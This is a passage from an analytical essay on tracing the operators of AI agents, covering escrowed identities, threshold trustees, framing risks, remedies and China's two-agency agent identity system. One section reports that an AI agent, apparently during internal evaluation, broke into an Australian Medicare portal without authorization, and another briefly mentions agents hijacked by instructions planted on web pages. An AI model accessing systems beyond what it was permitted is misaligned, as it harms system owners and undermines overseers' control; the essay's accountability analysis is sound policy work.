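2. At enrolment, the agent picks a secret u and sends the issuer I = u·G, which the issuer records next to the company's name. The agent's credential covers u, but the issuer never sees it.
3. With the cancellation, the agent picks a new random r and sends E₁ = r·G and E₂ = I + r·Z. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that I belongs to the credential it is using.
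4. After a justified complaint, the trustee computes E₂ − z·E₁. This equals I, because z·E₁ is the same point as r·Z. The issuer looks up I and finds the travel company.

The hotel can't match two visits because r changes every time. The trustee learns which point is inside, but it doesn't learn the company's name as long as the issuer is a separate organisation.

A group signature, which Chaum and van Heyst proposed in 1991, applies the same idea to a message. Any of the 400 top-level agents can sign a cancellation on behalf of the group. Anyone can check that a member signed it, and whoever holds the opening key can find out which one. This gives the hotel better evidence than a live exchange of questions and answers, because a hotel that chooses the questions could invent a convincing exchange afterwards but couldn't forge a group signature.

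Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2001) designed anonymous credentials in which revoking anonymity is optional. The travel agent could leave the encrypted identity out of its 190 daily searches and include it only in the ten calls that book, change or cancel something. No trustee could then reveal who was behind the searches, even under pressure. The agent can also attach conditions to the encrypted identity, such as "only for a complaint about this reservation, within six months". Nobody could alter those conditions later, although a dishonest trustee could ignore them.

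Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's design still requires everyone to trust whoever can revoke anonymity. He and colleagues report that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya recommended dividing that power among several parties.

### Three trustees out of five

Suppose five trustees share the opening key z so that any three of them can use it together. They jointly generate a hidden curve, f(t) = z + a·t + b·t², and trustee i receives only the value f(i). Any three values determine the curve and therefore z, but two reveal nothing about z.

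To open an identity, each participating trustee computes Dᵢ = f(i)·E₁. Trustees 1, 2 and 3, for example, can combine their results to get z·E₁ = 3·D₁ − 3·D₂ + D₃. Other groups of three use different multipliers. Nobody has to assemble the key z, so there is no complete key to steal.

If each trustee independently yields to improper pressure with probability 0.1, the chance that at least three yield is:

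10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

An improper trace therefore succeeds about 0.9% of the time. If each trustee is instead unavailable with probability 0.1, a proper trace fails only when at least three are unavailable, so it succeeds about 99.1% of the time. The table shows other thresholds.

| Trustees needed | Improper trace succeeds | Proper trace succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 90% |
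| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% |

Of these arrangements, only three of five does substantially better than a single trustee in both columns. But the 0.9% chance is for one attempt, and someone who tried to trace 100 agents would have a 58% chance of exposing at least one if the attempts were independent.

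The larger problem is that trustees may not yield independently. If one government can compel all five and does so improperly one time in ten, an improper trace succeeds 10% of the time, which is about 12 times the rate calculated for independent trustees and no better than having one trustee. If the government makes compliance a legal duty, it can open any identity. He and his colleagues doubt that a national system could avoid this, because the state would in practice appoint the trustees.

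Spreading the trustees across countries helps, although less than one might hope:

- A government that controls one trustee needs two of the other four to yield, which happens 5.2% of the time.
- With two trustees under its control, it needs only one of the remaining three, and succeeds 27% of the time.
- With three, it needs nobody else.

Foreign trustees may also respond slowly to legitimate requests. If each is unavailable 30% of the time, a legitimate trace succeeds only 84% of the time. Trustees in five countries are still not independent if they all run software from one supplier, since a single malicious update could reach all of them.

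### Protection against framing

A trace that names the wrong company can do serious damage. The issuer, a trustee or the hotel might lie, and each lie requires a different safeguard.

The issuer knows I but not u, and producing a valid proof containing I requires knowing u, so the issuer can't send a cancellation in the existing agent's name. It could, however, enrol a second agent and falsely list it under the travel company. To prevent this, the court should require the company's signature on I, made with a key that someone other than the issuer has confirmed.

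A trustee could claim that the encrypted identity contained a different point. Each trustee should therefore attach a zero-knowledge proof that it used its real share of the key to compute Dᵢ. Anyone can check these proofs and repeat the final calculation, so dishonest trustees can refuse to help but can't change the answer.

The agent's signature on the request also prevents the hotel from altering its record to make a harmless request look like a cancellation. But the signature doesn't show that the travel company wanted the room cancelled. A thief may have copied the agent's signing key, or instructions planted on a web page may have hijacked the agent. In either case, tracing the signature correctly identifies the operator, but the operator may itself be a victim.

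A correct trace should start an inquiry rather than settle liability. The operator should be notified, because it can't contest a trace it doesn't know about. It should also be able to see the evidence, show that it had reported a stolen key, and produce its own record of the customer's instruction.

### The case against built-in access

Security researchers have long argued against giving authorities a built-in way around encryption. Abelson and colleagues did so in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) and again in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), when governments were demanding access to encrypted messages. They argued that such access creates valuable targets for attackers and makes systems more complex, so they are easier to get wrong. They also said it conflicts with the practice of destroying keys after use, which stops someone who later steals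 a key from reading old messages, and that other governments would demand the same access, including some that would abuse it.

The danger has a precedent in phone networks. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the lawful-interception feature in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

Identity escrow has similar weaknesses. If the 40,000 agents each make ten traceable calls a day, relying parties will hold 72 million encrypted identities after six months. Someone who obtained those records and the opening key could group all the calls by agent. If they also had the issuer's list, they could name every operator.

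Escrow also removes the lasting anonymity of BBS proofs, because the ciphertext contains the operator's identity and a quantum computer could decrypt it by recovering the private key z from the public key Z. Quantum-resistant encryption would solve this, but the agent would need a more demanding proof that it had encrypted the right identity.

He and colleagues respond to three of the objections. They consider the problem of a single target solved if no one organisation can complete a trace. They claim only a partial answer on complexity, and it relies on separating institutions, which wouldn't make it simpler for five trustees to generate, back up and replace shares of a key. They admit that no architecture resolves the worry about precedent, which is that a power created for serious crime can spread to minor offences and civil disputes.

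They also argue that the choice is narrower than critics suggest, because no major jurisdiction allows fully untraceable financial or contractual activity at scale. This is a reasonable point about purchases, but it doesn't justify making searches traceable, since a person can search for flights today without proving who they are.

The case against access seems weaker for agents' bookings than for private messages. Opening an identity reveals who operates an agent, not everything its user has said, and the travel company's name is already in a public register. Most of the objections still apply to someone who runs an agent at home. A designer can reduce the damage by limiting tracing to calls that could hurt others and by using a new opening key each month. A stolen key would then expose about 12 million calls instead of 72 million. If the trustees destroy each key six months after its month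 ends, a later theft can't expose that month's calls.

### Where a trace stops

A trace can work perfectly and still lead to a front man, someone who lends or sells their name to the real operator. He et al. assume that this will happen because every real-name registration system has produced a market in verified accounts. The problem is worse if people can prove their identity once and then add as many agents as they like. Suppose a front man charges €50. One would be enough for 500 agents, but if each private person could register only five, the real operator would need 100 front men, at a total of €5,000. Such a limit makes front men more expensive to use but doesn't eliminate the market, and investigators will still have to follow payments to find the real operator.

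If an agent presents no credential, investigators can't use one to identify its operator. The hotel can refuse cancellations from agents without credentials, but if it lets people cancel on its website, an agent can pretend to be a person. Sending a confirmation message to whoever made the booking would catch unauthorized cancellations by either. Otherwise, investigators can use payment details and network addresses, as they would for any other online offence.

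If the operator is abroad, the stranger may need a foreign court's help twice, first to reveal the operator's identity and then to collect damages. He and colleagues point out that no agreements yet exist for recognising agent identities across borders. They also argue that a country with strong legal protections should refuse to reveal identities to countries without such protections. That would protect users from abusive governments, but would sometimes leave a genuine victim unable to learn who harmed them.

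Victims also can't start a trace in such a system. He and colleagues defend this rule because, if any injured person could learn an operator's name, a competitor or a platform could claim an injury to get it. But the rule makes small claims not worth pursuing. If replacing the room costs €300 and a court application costs €1,000, a sensible victim will give up.

A separate mail service could relay the stranger's claim to the travel company. The agent could include a one-time address at the service with each cancellation, and the hotel could pass this address to the stranger. The travel company would collect the claim and could pay it without giving its name. If it didn't reply within, say, two weeks, the trustees could treat that as a reason to reveal its identity. The hotel could also apply to the trustees for several victims at once, so that the victims could share the cost.

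### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that no individuals' medical records were accessed.

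Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

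An identity system would have shortened little of the delay. OpenAI was both the agent's developer and its operator, so once it came forward, nobody needed to trace the agent. The longest delay, up to 54 days, came before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. Better monitoring inside the company might have shortened it, but a credential wouldn't have. A reporting deadline directly addresses the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the breach and the agency didn't.

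The agent also might not have had a credential. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes it as acting during internal training and evaluation, so an issuer that certifies commercial agents would probably never have seen it. Any rule would have to cover test agents too, for example by requiring a company to sign every request that leaves its network.

With such signatures, the agency could have searched its logs for OpenAI's traffic as soon as it suspected a problem, and it would have known whom to call. If the credential had also named an emergency contact at each organisation, the warning could have gone to that contact instead of a public inbox. But the agency would still have needed to notice the intrusion and keep its logs for long enough. A hotel or government office that deletes its records after 30 days could not have investigated this breach by the time the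 email arrived.

Signatures could have mattered more if OpenAI had stayed silent about the breach. A company has a stronger reason to report a breach when it knows others can trace the breach to it. The Medicare case can't show how large this benefit is, because OpenAI reported the breach.

The case also shows that identifying an agent's operator is not enough to secure a remedy. More than three months after the breach, although the operator was known and apologetic, VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) still treated legal responsibility as an open question. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported calls for a prosecution.

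Tracing an agent to its operator gives a court a defendant, but legislators still have to decide what the operator is liable for. In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which also reported that officials would examine a "failure to prevent" offence. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations didn't themselves create a reporting duty or set a start date.

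### Remedies that need no name

The stranger wants a room or €300, and may not care who pays. Three arrangements could provide the money without revealing the operator.

The first is a deposit. Ramil and colleagues want operators to tie collateral to an agent's actions in advance, because in some financial systems one malicious action can empty a fund before anybody can settle a dispute. In the invented example, the travel company could deposit €500 per agent with an independent body, and each agent could prove to the hotel that its deposit existed. An arbitrator would pay justified claims from the deposit. This would tie up €20 million across 40,000 agents, and a €500 deposit still wouldn't cover large losses, such as the €15,000 lost if a bug cancelled 50 reservations.

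A temporary deposit for each risky action would cost less. If the agent put down €300 when it cancelled a reservation and got the money back two weeks later, the cost at 5% annual interest would be about 58 cents. But the deposit has to be held until the victim would normally notice the harm. A two-week hold might end on the day the stranger arrived, so the hotel should keep the deposit until a few days after the planned stay.

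Insurance is an alternative to a large deposit that spreads the cost of losses across operators. Suppose one in every 100,000 of the agents' traceable calls causes a €300 loss. The 40,000 agents make 146 million of these calls a year, so there would be 1,460 losses, totaling €438,000. That is about €11 per agent a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. A home operator could afford this much more easily than the deposit.

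The EU requires every member state to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified vehicles. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by AI agents, even when the agent presented no credential, but insured operators would then pay for harm done by uninsured ones.

Insurance may not cover deliberate harm, which is the kind of harm operators use front men to commit. And if the insurer can't tell which agent caused a loss, it will charge careless and careful operators the same premium. The agent could encrypt its policy number so that only the insurer can read it. The operator would then be anonymous to the people and businesses the agent deals with, but the insurer would hold both the operator's name and a history of complaints.

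If the platform were liable, the stranger could easily find whom to sue, because the signature on an agent's requests identifies the platform. The platform would pay first and recover the money from the travel company under their contract. Liability would also give the platform a reason to prevent further losses, which it is well placed to do because it can see a faulty agent's actions across many hotels and switch the agent off.

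Liability also gives the platform a reason to watch customers more closely and to reject small operators whose agents look risky. Platforms might demand more identity documents than any issuer would have required. Liability doesn't help with agents that people run on their own computers, or with platforms in countries where the person harmed can't enforce a judgment.

For the travel agents, insurance with the platform as a backup looks like the best remedy for ordinary mistakes. The designer could let the insurer pay any claim up to €1,000 without tracing the operator, as long as the hotel's record supports the claim. Tracing would still be necessary when losses exceeded the cover, when the same agent kept causing harm, or when somebody had acted deliberately, because paying the victim doesn't stop a fraudster from starting again.

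## China's two-agency identity system

Splitting an opening key among five trustees protects an operator no better than giving it to one if the same government can compel all five. A national system in China has the same weakness, since it splits information between two bodies of the same government. One body knows who an operator is and the other knows which agents that operator runs, so neither can connect an agent to a name without the other. In the design, published in July 2026, He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding.

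The paper is an insider account. Yifan He, the lead author, is the chief executive of Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company that helped develop the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three authors work for public bodies that run the system or check identities for it. The paper discloses these interests and reports no deployment data. The system is closed, so outsiders can't test whether it works as described. The paper's admissions are more useful than its favorable claims because all four authors had an interest in leaving them out.

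### Did it launch?

He and colleagues said that the system was built and would open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether it did. Several Chinese identity schemes for agents started around that time, but none is clearly this one:

- In July, a state television report, 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), said that more than 2,000 agents had received identity codes under new national standards.
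- In September, a government research institute, CAICT, began trials of its own agent identity network in Xiamen, having started in Beijing, according to 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).
- In October, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), where one of the paper's authors works, launched a platform with Alibaba Cloud. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes a design based on domain names, certificates and a tamper-proof log, with no mention of the two agencies.
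- On 4 November, a conference in Wuzhen saw the release of a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities. The report in 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过* (2026) doesn't name its operator, so this could be the two-agency system or another rival.

The overlap between schemes could weaken privacy. If an agent registers in two schemes with the same key, and the second publishes a certificate with the operator's name, anyone could look up the name that the first is meant to keep private.

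He and colleagues have promised to publish results after the launch, including a candid account of at least one failure. Some of the figures are government data, which they may withhold or give only as a range. They have also committed not to treat a low number of traces as a success, because it could equally mean that few people use the system or that the system is too new to have attracted serious misuse.

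### Enrolment and linking

The system treats companies and people differently. A national register of organisations would confirm the invented travel company's identity. He et al. focus on individuals, whose identities are not already public, so the example here is someone who runs a travel agent at home.

1. The operator opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app redirects them to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which is the police ministry.
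2. The police service checks who they are, using a face scan and a test that the camera is seeing a live person.
3. The service tells SIC that the person is genuine and sends a pairwise identifier for them, called the pairwise reference, but no name.
4. SIC gives the person a lasting digital identifier, called a DID. Steps 1 to 4 happen only once per person.
5. The operator installs a connector, which is software from SIC, on their own device. The agent creates a key pair and registers its public key with SIC.
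6. SIC signs a credential that ties the agent's key to the DID. The credential contains neither the operator's name nor the pairwise reference.

CNNIC also gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address. Other software can use it to find the agent's public key and its current location on the network. According to He and colleagues, this address reveals nothing about the operator. But if the agent runs on a home computer, someone might be able to trace its network location to the household through the internet provider.

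To add another agent, the operator repeats only the last two steps. Helper agents that share the first agent's connector skip those steps too, because they use its key and credential. As a result, a signature can't show which of these agents acted.

The police service wasn't designed for agents. It opened to the public under 公安部's regulation *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), which took effect on 15 July 2025. It issues people an "internet code" of letters and digits and a certificate that contains the code. Wang (2025) explains in *New measure to ensure online safety* that the code includes no readable identity information, so a person can prove to a website that they are real without giving their name. SIC connects to the service as a website would and receives the pairwise reference. Half of the split therefore already existed, and He and colleagues added the part that covers agents.

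### A booking and a trace

When the agent books a hotel room, its connector generates a fresh proof from the credential. The hotel verifies that a real, identified person is behind the agent, and keeps the proof.

If the agent then cancels a stranger's reservation, a trace has three steps:

1. The hotel gives investigators its record of the cancellation, which contains the agent's public identifier.
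2. A legal authority orders SIC to hand over the pairwise reference for that agent.
3. The authority takes the reference to the police service and orders it to supply the name.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel or airline | Proofs of the agent's calls, under its public identifier | The operator's name, DID and pairwise reference |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, network location and public key | Any record of who operates it |
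| SIC | The pairwise reference, the DID, and the keys and addresses of all the operator's agents | The operator's name |
| Police identity service | The pairwise reference and the operator's name | Any record of the agents |
| Legal authority, after both orders | The agent, the reference and the name | Nothing it needs for the trace |

The police service takes part at enrolment and during a trace, but not in the bookings. This is an advantage over a login system in which the identity provider must confirm every visit. But because the reference is specific to SIC, the police service must know from enrolment that the person signed up with SIC, and it could list everyone who has done so.

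### What the split achieves

The system protects operators' privacy most strongly against businesses. Even if all 22 sites in the hypothetical booking pooled their records, they wouldn't learn the operator's name from the identity system. If they worked out the name from what the agent did, they still wouldn't automatically find the operator's other agents, because the proofs don't reveal the DID that connects them.

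The split also limits what a data thief could get. The police service holds the names and SIC holds the agent records, so someone who copied one agency's records would get only one of the two, whereas someone who copied an ordinary registry would get both.

It should also make improper traces rarer. In the earlier calculation, each trustee yielded to improper pressure one time in ten. If each agency independently did the same, both would yield 1% of the time, close to the 0.9% for three trustees out of five. Legitimate traces would be less reliable because they need both agencies. If each agency were independently unavailable one time in ten, a legitimate trace would succeed only 81% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the trustees.

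But the agencies are probably not independent. Both are part of the same state, which can lawfully compel them, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They also list law-enforcement authorities among those who may trace an agent, and the police ministry already runs the service that holds the names. A police investigator might therefore need to persuade only one outside body, SIC. In the example, that would raise the chance of an improper trace from 1% back to 10%.

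The paper doesn't address this overlap and treats the legal authority as separate from both agencies. A designer who copies the system should give the names to a body that doesn't investigate crimes.

### What the authors concede, and what they miss

He and colleagues say that the separation is institutional and not cryptographic. The rules allow each agency to respond only to a valid legal order, but the software would not stop it from responding to an improper one. They also accept that the state could combine the two sets of records in bulk if the law allowed it. This would be easy because both sets contain the same pairwise references, so someone with copies of both could name the operators of 40,000 agents almost as quickly as the operator of one.

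Abuse would be hard to detect afterwards. Each agency can log its own step, but no one, not even an oversight body, can currently combine the two logs to follow a trace from agent to name. He et al. see a conflict, since anyone who could combine them would hold both halves of the link between agent and name. They suggest an oversight body with the power to demand both logs.

A simpler check might avoid much of the conflict. Both agencies could record the case number of each order and give an auditor only the case numbers and dates. If SIC had released 120 references but the police service had resolved 130, the auditor would know something was wrong without learning about any agent or person. This wouldn't catch misuse if both agencies falsified their logs, but it would make secret misuse by one of them riskier.

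The operator doesn't find out about a trace. The paper says that neither agency could notify them, because neither knows that a person has been identified. That seems wrong about the police service, which has just looked up the person's name. It could send a notice once the investigation no longer required secrecy, even without knowing which agent was involved.

SIC can also build a profile of a person without knowing their name. All of a person's agents share one pairwise reference, so if the home operator has separate agents for travel, banking and job applications, SIC can tell that they belong to the same person. He and colleagues note that giving each agent a different reference would prevent this. But separate references would also make it harder to trace several agents to one operator, or to block them all.

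How detailed the profile is depends on what SIC can observe. The agent's proofs and address lookups pass through SIC's connector, and outsiders can't inspect the system to see what the connector reports. The paper also doesn't explain how a hotel learns that SIC has revoked a credential. If the hotel has to ask SIC during every call instead of checking a published status list, SIC sees every use of the credential.

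The power to block agents gets less attention than tracing but could affect more people. SIC can cut off all of a person's agents at their next verified call without knowing who the person is. The rules allow this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, but SIC is technically able to act alone. The two-agency split doesn't prevent this, because the police service plays no part in the block. He and colleagues haven't settled which agencies may request a block, whether it also cancels existing credentials, or how the person could appeal. Someone whose agents pay the rent and handle medical appointments might suffer more from losing them than from being traced.

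The protection against framing also has a gap. He and colleagues argue that an outsider can't forge a link between an innocent person and an agent, because creating one requires the person to pass the police check. But someone inside SIC might add a false entry afterwards. A court could check the entry against the operator's signature on the agent's public key, provided SIC couldn't create that signature itself. He and colleagues don't say that SIC keeps these signatures.

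Some people can't enrol. Face recognition fails more often for some groups than for others, and anyone the police service rejects can't use any service that requires the credential. The paper can't specify how they could appeal, because the police service controls that process.

He and colleagues say a critic could call their design "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that enrolment is voluntary, that businesses can't see names and that neither agency can trace anyone alone. But they accept that the design is defensible only where something credibly constrains the authority that orders traces.

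### Is business or the state the greater threat?

To decide where such a system is appropriate, He and colleagues ask whether operators have more to fear from businesses or from the state. If businesses are the greater threat, hiding names from them while leaving the state able to trace may be a good exchange. Operators should control their own credentials if the state is the greater threat. The system also requires that agents' actions have legal consequences, since there is otherwise little reason to trace them, and that courts credibly constrain whoever orders a trace. Where courts don't, the paper's advice is "do not deploy escrow here".

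The condition about courts matters most, because the design is unsuitable for a country that fails it, however businesses and the state compare there. That comparison is also hard to make for a whole country, because people in the same place face different threats. The home operator might worry mainly about airlines and data brokers, while a labour activist using identical software might worry mainly about the police, so one national default can't suit both.

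The Chinese government justifies the police identity service as a way to limit how much personal information businesses collect. The Ministry of Public Security's explanation of the draft regulation, *关于起草《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法（征求意见稿）》的说明*, says that websites use real-name rules as a reason to collect and keep more personal information than they should. It says the service would be voluntary and would let people satisfy those rules without giving websites their names.

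This is a sensible answer to a real problem, and it should reduce the number of companies that can leak someone's identity. But the problem arises partly because the state requires people to register under their real names, and having companies collect less data doesn't show that the state is less of a threat than they are.

Critics in China have argued the opposite. When the government published its draft in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the plan to the health codes that had controlled people's movements during the pandemic. Lao warned that it would make everyone's online behaviour easier to monitor. The regulation keeps users' names from websites, but this doesn't address the objection to monitoring by the state.

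He and colleagues decline to say whether China meets their condition about courts, which they consider a legal question outside their expertise, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. They write that a trace requires a valid legal instrument, but don't say that a judge must issue it. The relevant article of China's Data Security Law requires police and state security bodies to go through strict approval procedures before they obtain data for an investigation, and requires organisations to cooperate, but it doesn't mention a court either. Unless some other rule requires an independent judge to approve police requests to SIC, the system doesn't meet the condition.

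Their defence also depends on enrolment staying voluntary. Even without a change in the law, operators would have little choice but to enrol if most hotels and airlines demanded the credential. The government has also begun to ask for identity codes. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), China's industry ministry issued a notice in November 2026 saying that agents used on phones and other devices should have a unique identity code, with reference to the new national standards.

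This is a step toward making the two-agency system compulsory, but it isn't compulsory yet. According to 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, the standards are guidance documents, and the report of the notice doesn't mention any requirement that a code lead to a verified person. He and colleagues say that their analysis would have to be redone if the law required operators to enrol.

They also predict that if countries with strong courts refuse tracing requests from countries without them, agents from the two groups will find it hard to deal with each other, and the market will split. Others can check this by watching whether countries agree to recognise each other's agent identities. China is already promoting its agent standards abroad, with an English translation published and Russian and Arabic versions planned, but adopting a common format doesn't oblige a country to honour another's tracing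 requests.

### Wallets, agencies and trustees

He and colleagues compare their design with wallets that users control and with opening by a group of trustees. They have a stake in their own design, but the comparison is fairly candid, since they concede that trustees protect better against abuse. The table applies the same questions to all three options, using three trustees out of five for the trustee option.

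| | Wallet held by the operator | Two state agencies | Three of five trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a business see? | What the operator agrees to show | No name | No name |
| Who can reveal a hidden name? | The operator | An authority that gets both halves | Any three trustees, with the issuer's record |
| What prevents an improper trace? | The operator can refuse | Rules at both agencies | Nobody can decrypt the identity until three trustees help |
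| What if the operator won't cooperate? | There is no built-in way to trace them | The trace can still go ahead | The trace can go ahead if three trustees are available |
| Who could count all the traces? | There are no built-in traces to count | An auditor with records from both agencies | An auditor with honest logs from any three trustees |

The last entry for trustees follows because every trace involves three of the five, so any other group of three must include at least one trustee who took part.

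He et al. object to wallets for three reasons. An operator can refuse to disclose anything, an agent that makes thousands of decisions can't ask its user about each disclosure, and investigators have no built-in way to identify an operator who won't cooperate. The objection about asking the user is weak, because the user can set rules in advance, just as AP2 lets them approve the conditions of a purchase. The objection about refusal also applies partly to the Chinese system, since enrolment is voluntary and a service has to decide whether to accept agents without credentials.

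The third objection is stronger, but it understates how easily the EU's current wallets can be traced. If a hotel passes an issuer's signature back to the issuer, the issuer can recognise it. The EU bans such tracking, but the ban is only a legal barrier, much like the one between the two Chinese agencies. A wallet that used BBS or Longfellow proofs would prevent this kind of tracing, leaving a victim with no way to find an operator unwilling to be identified.

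Trustees could solve that problem while making improper traces technically harder. But shared keys and state-appointed trustees present difficulties, and He and colleagues object that switching would require changing the national identity service, which the agent system doesn't control.

The national service might not have to change. SIC could encrypt each pairwise reference with the trustees' public key as soon as it arrived, then delete the readable copy. The police service would work as before. A legal authority that compelled both agencies would find only encrypted references at SIC, and would need three trustees to open one.

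Under this arrangement, SIC could no longer easily recognise someone who enrolled twice, so a person whose agents had been blocked might start again under a new DID. Both agencies would have to delete or blur enrolment times, because otherwise someone could match a face scan at 10:42 with a DID issued a few seconds later. Operators would have to trust SIC to delete the readable references, and the government could still order it to keep them for new users. But operators who had already enrolled would be safer than they are now, and their safety would no longer depend entirely on the two agencies following the rules.
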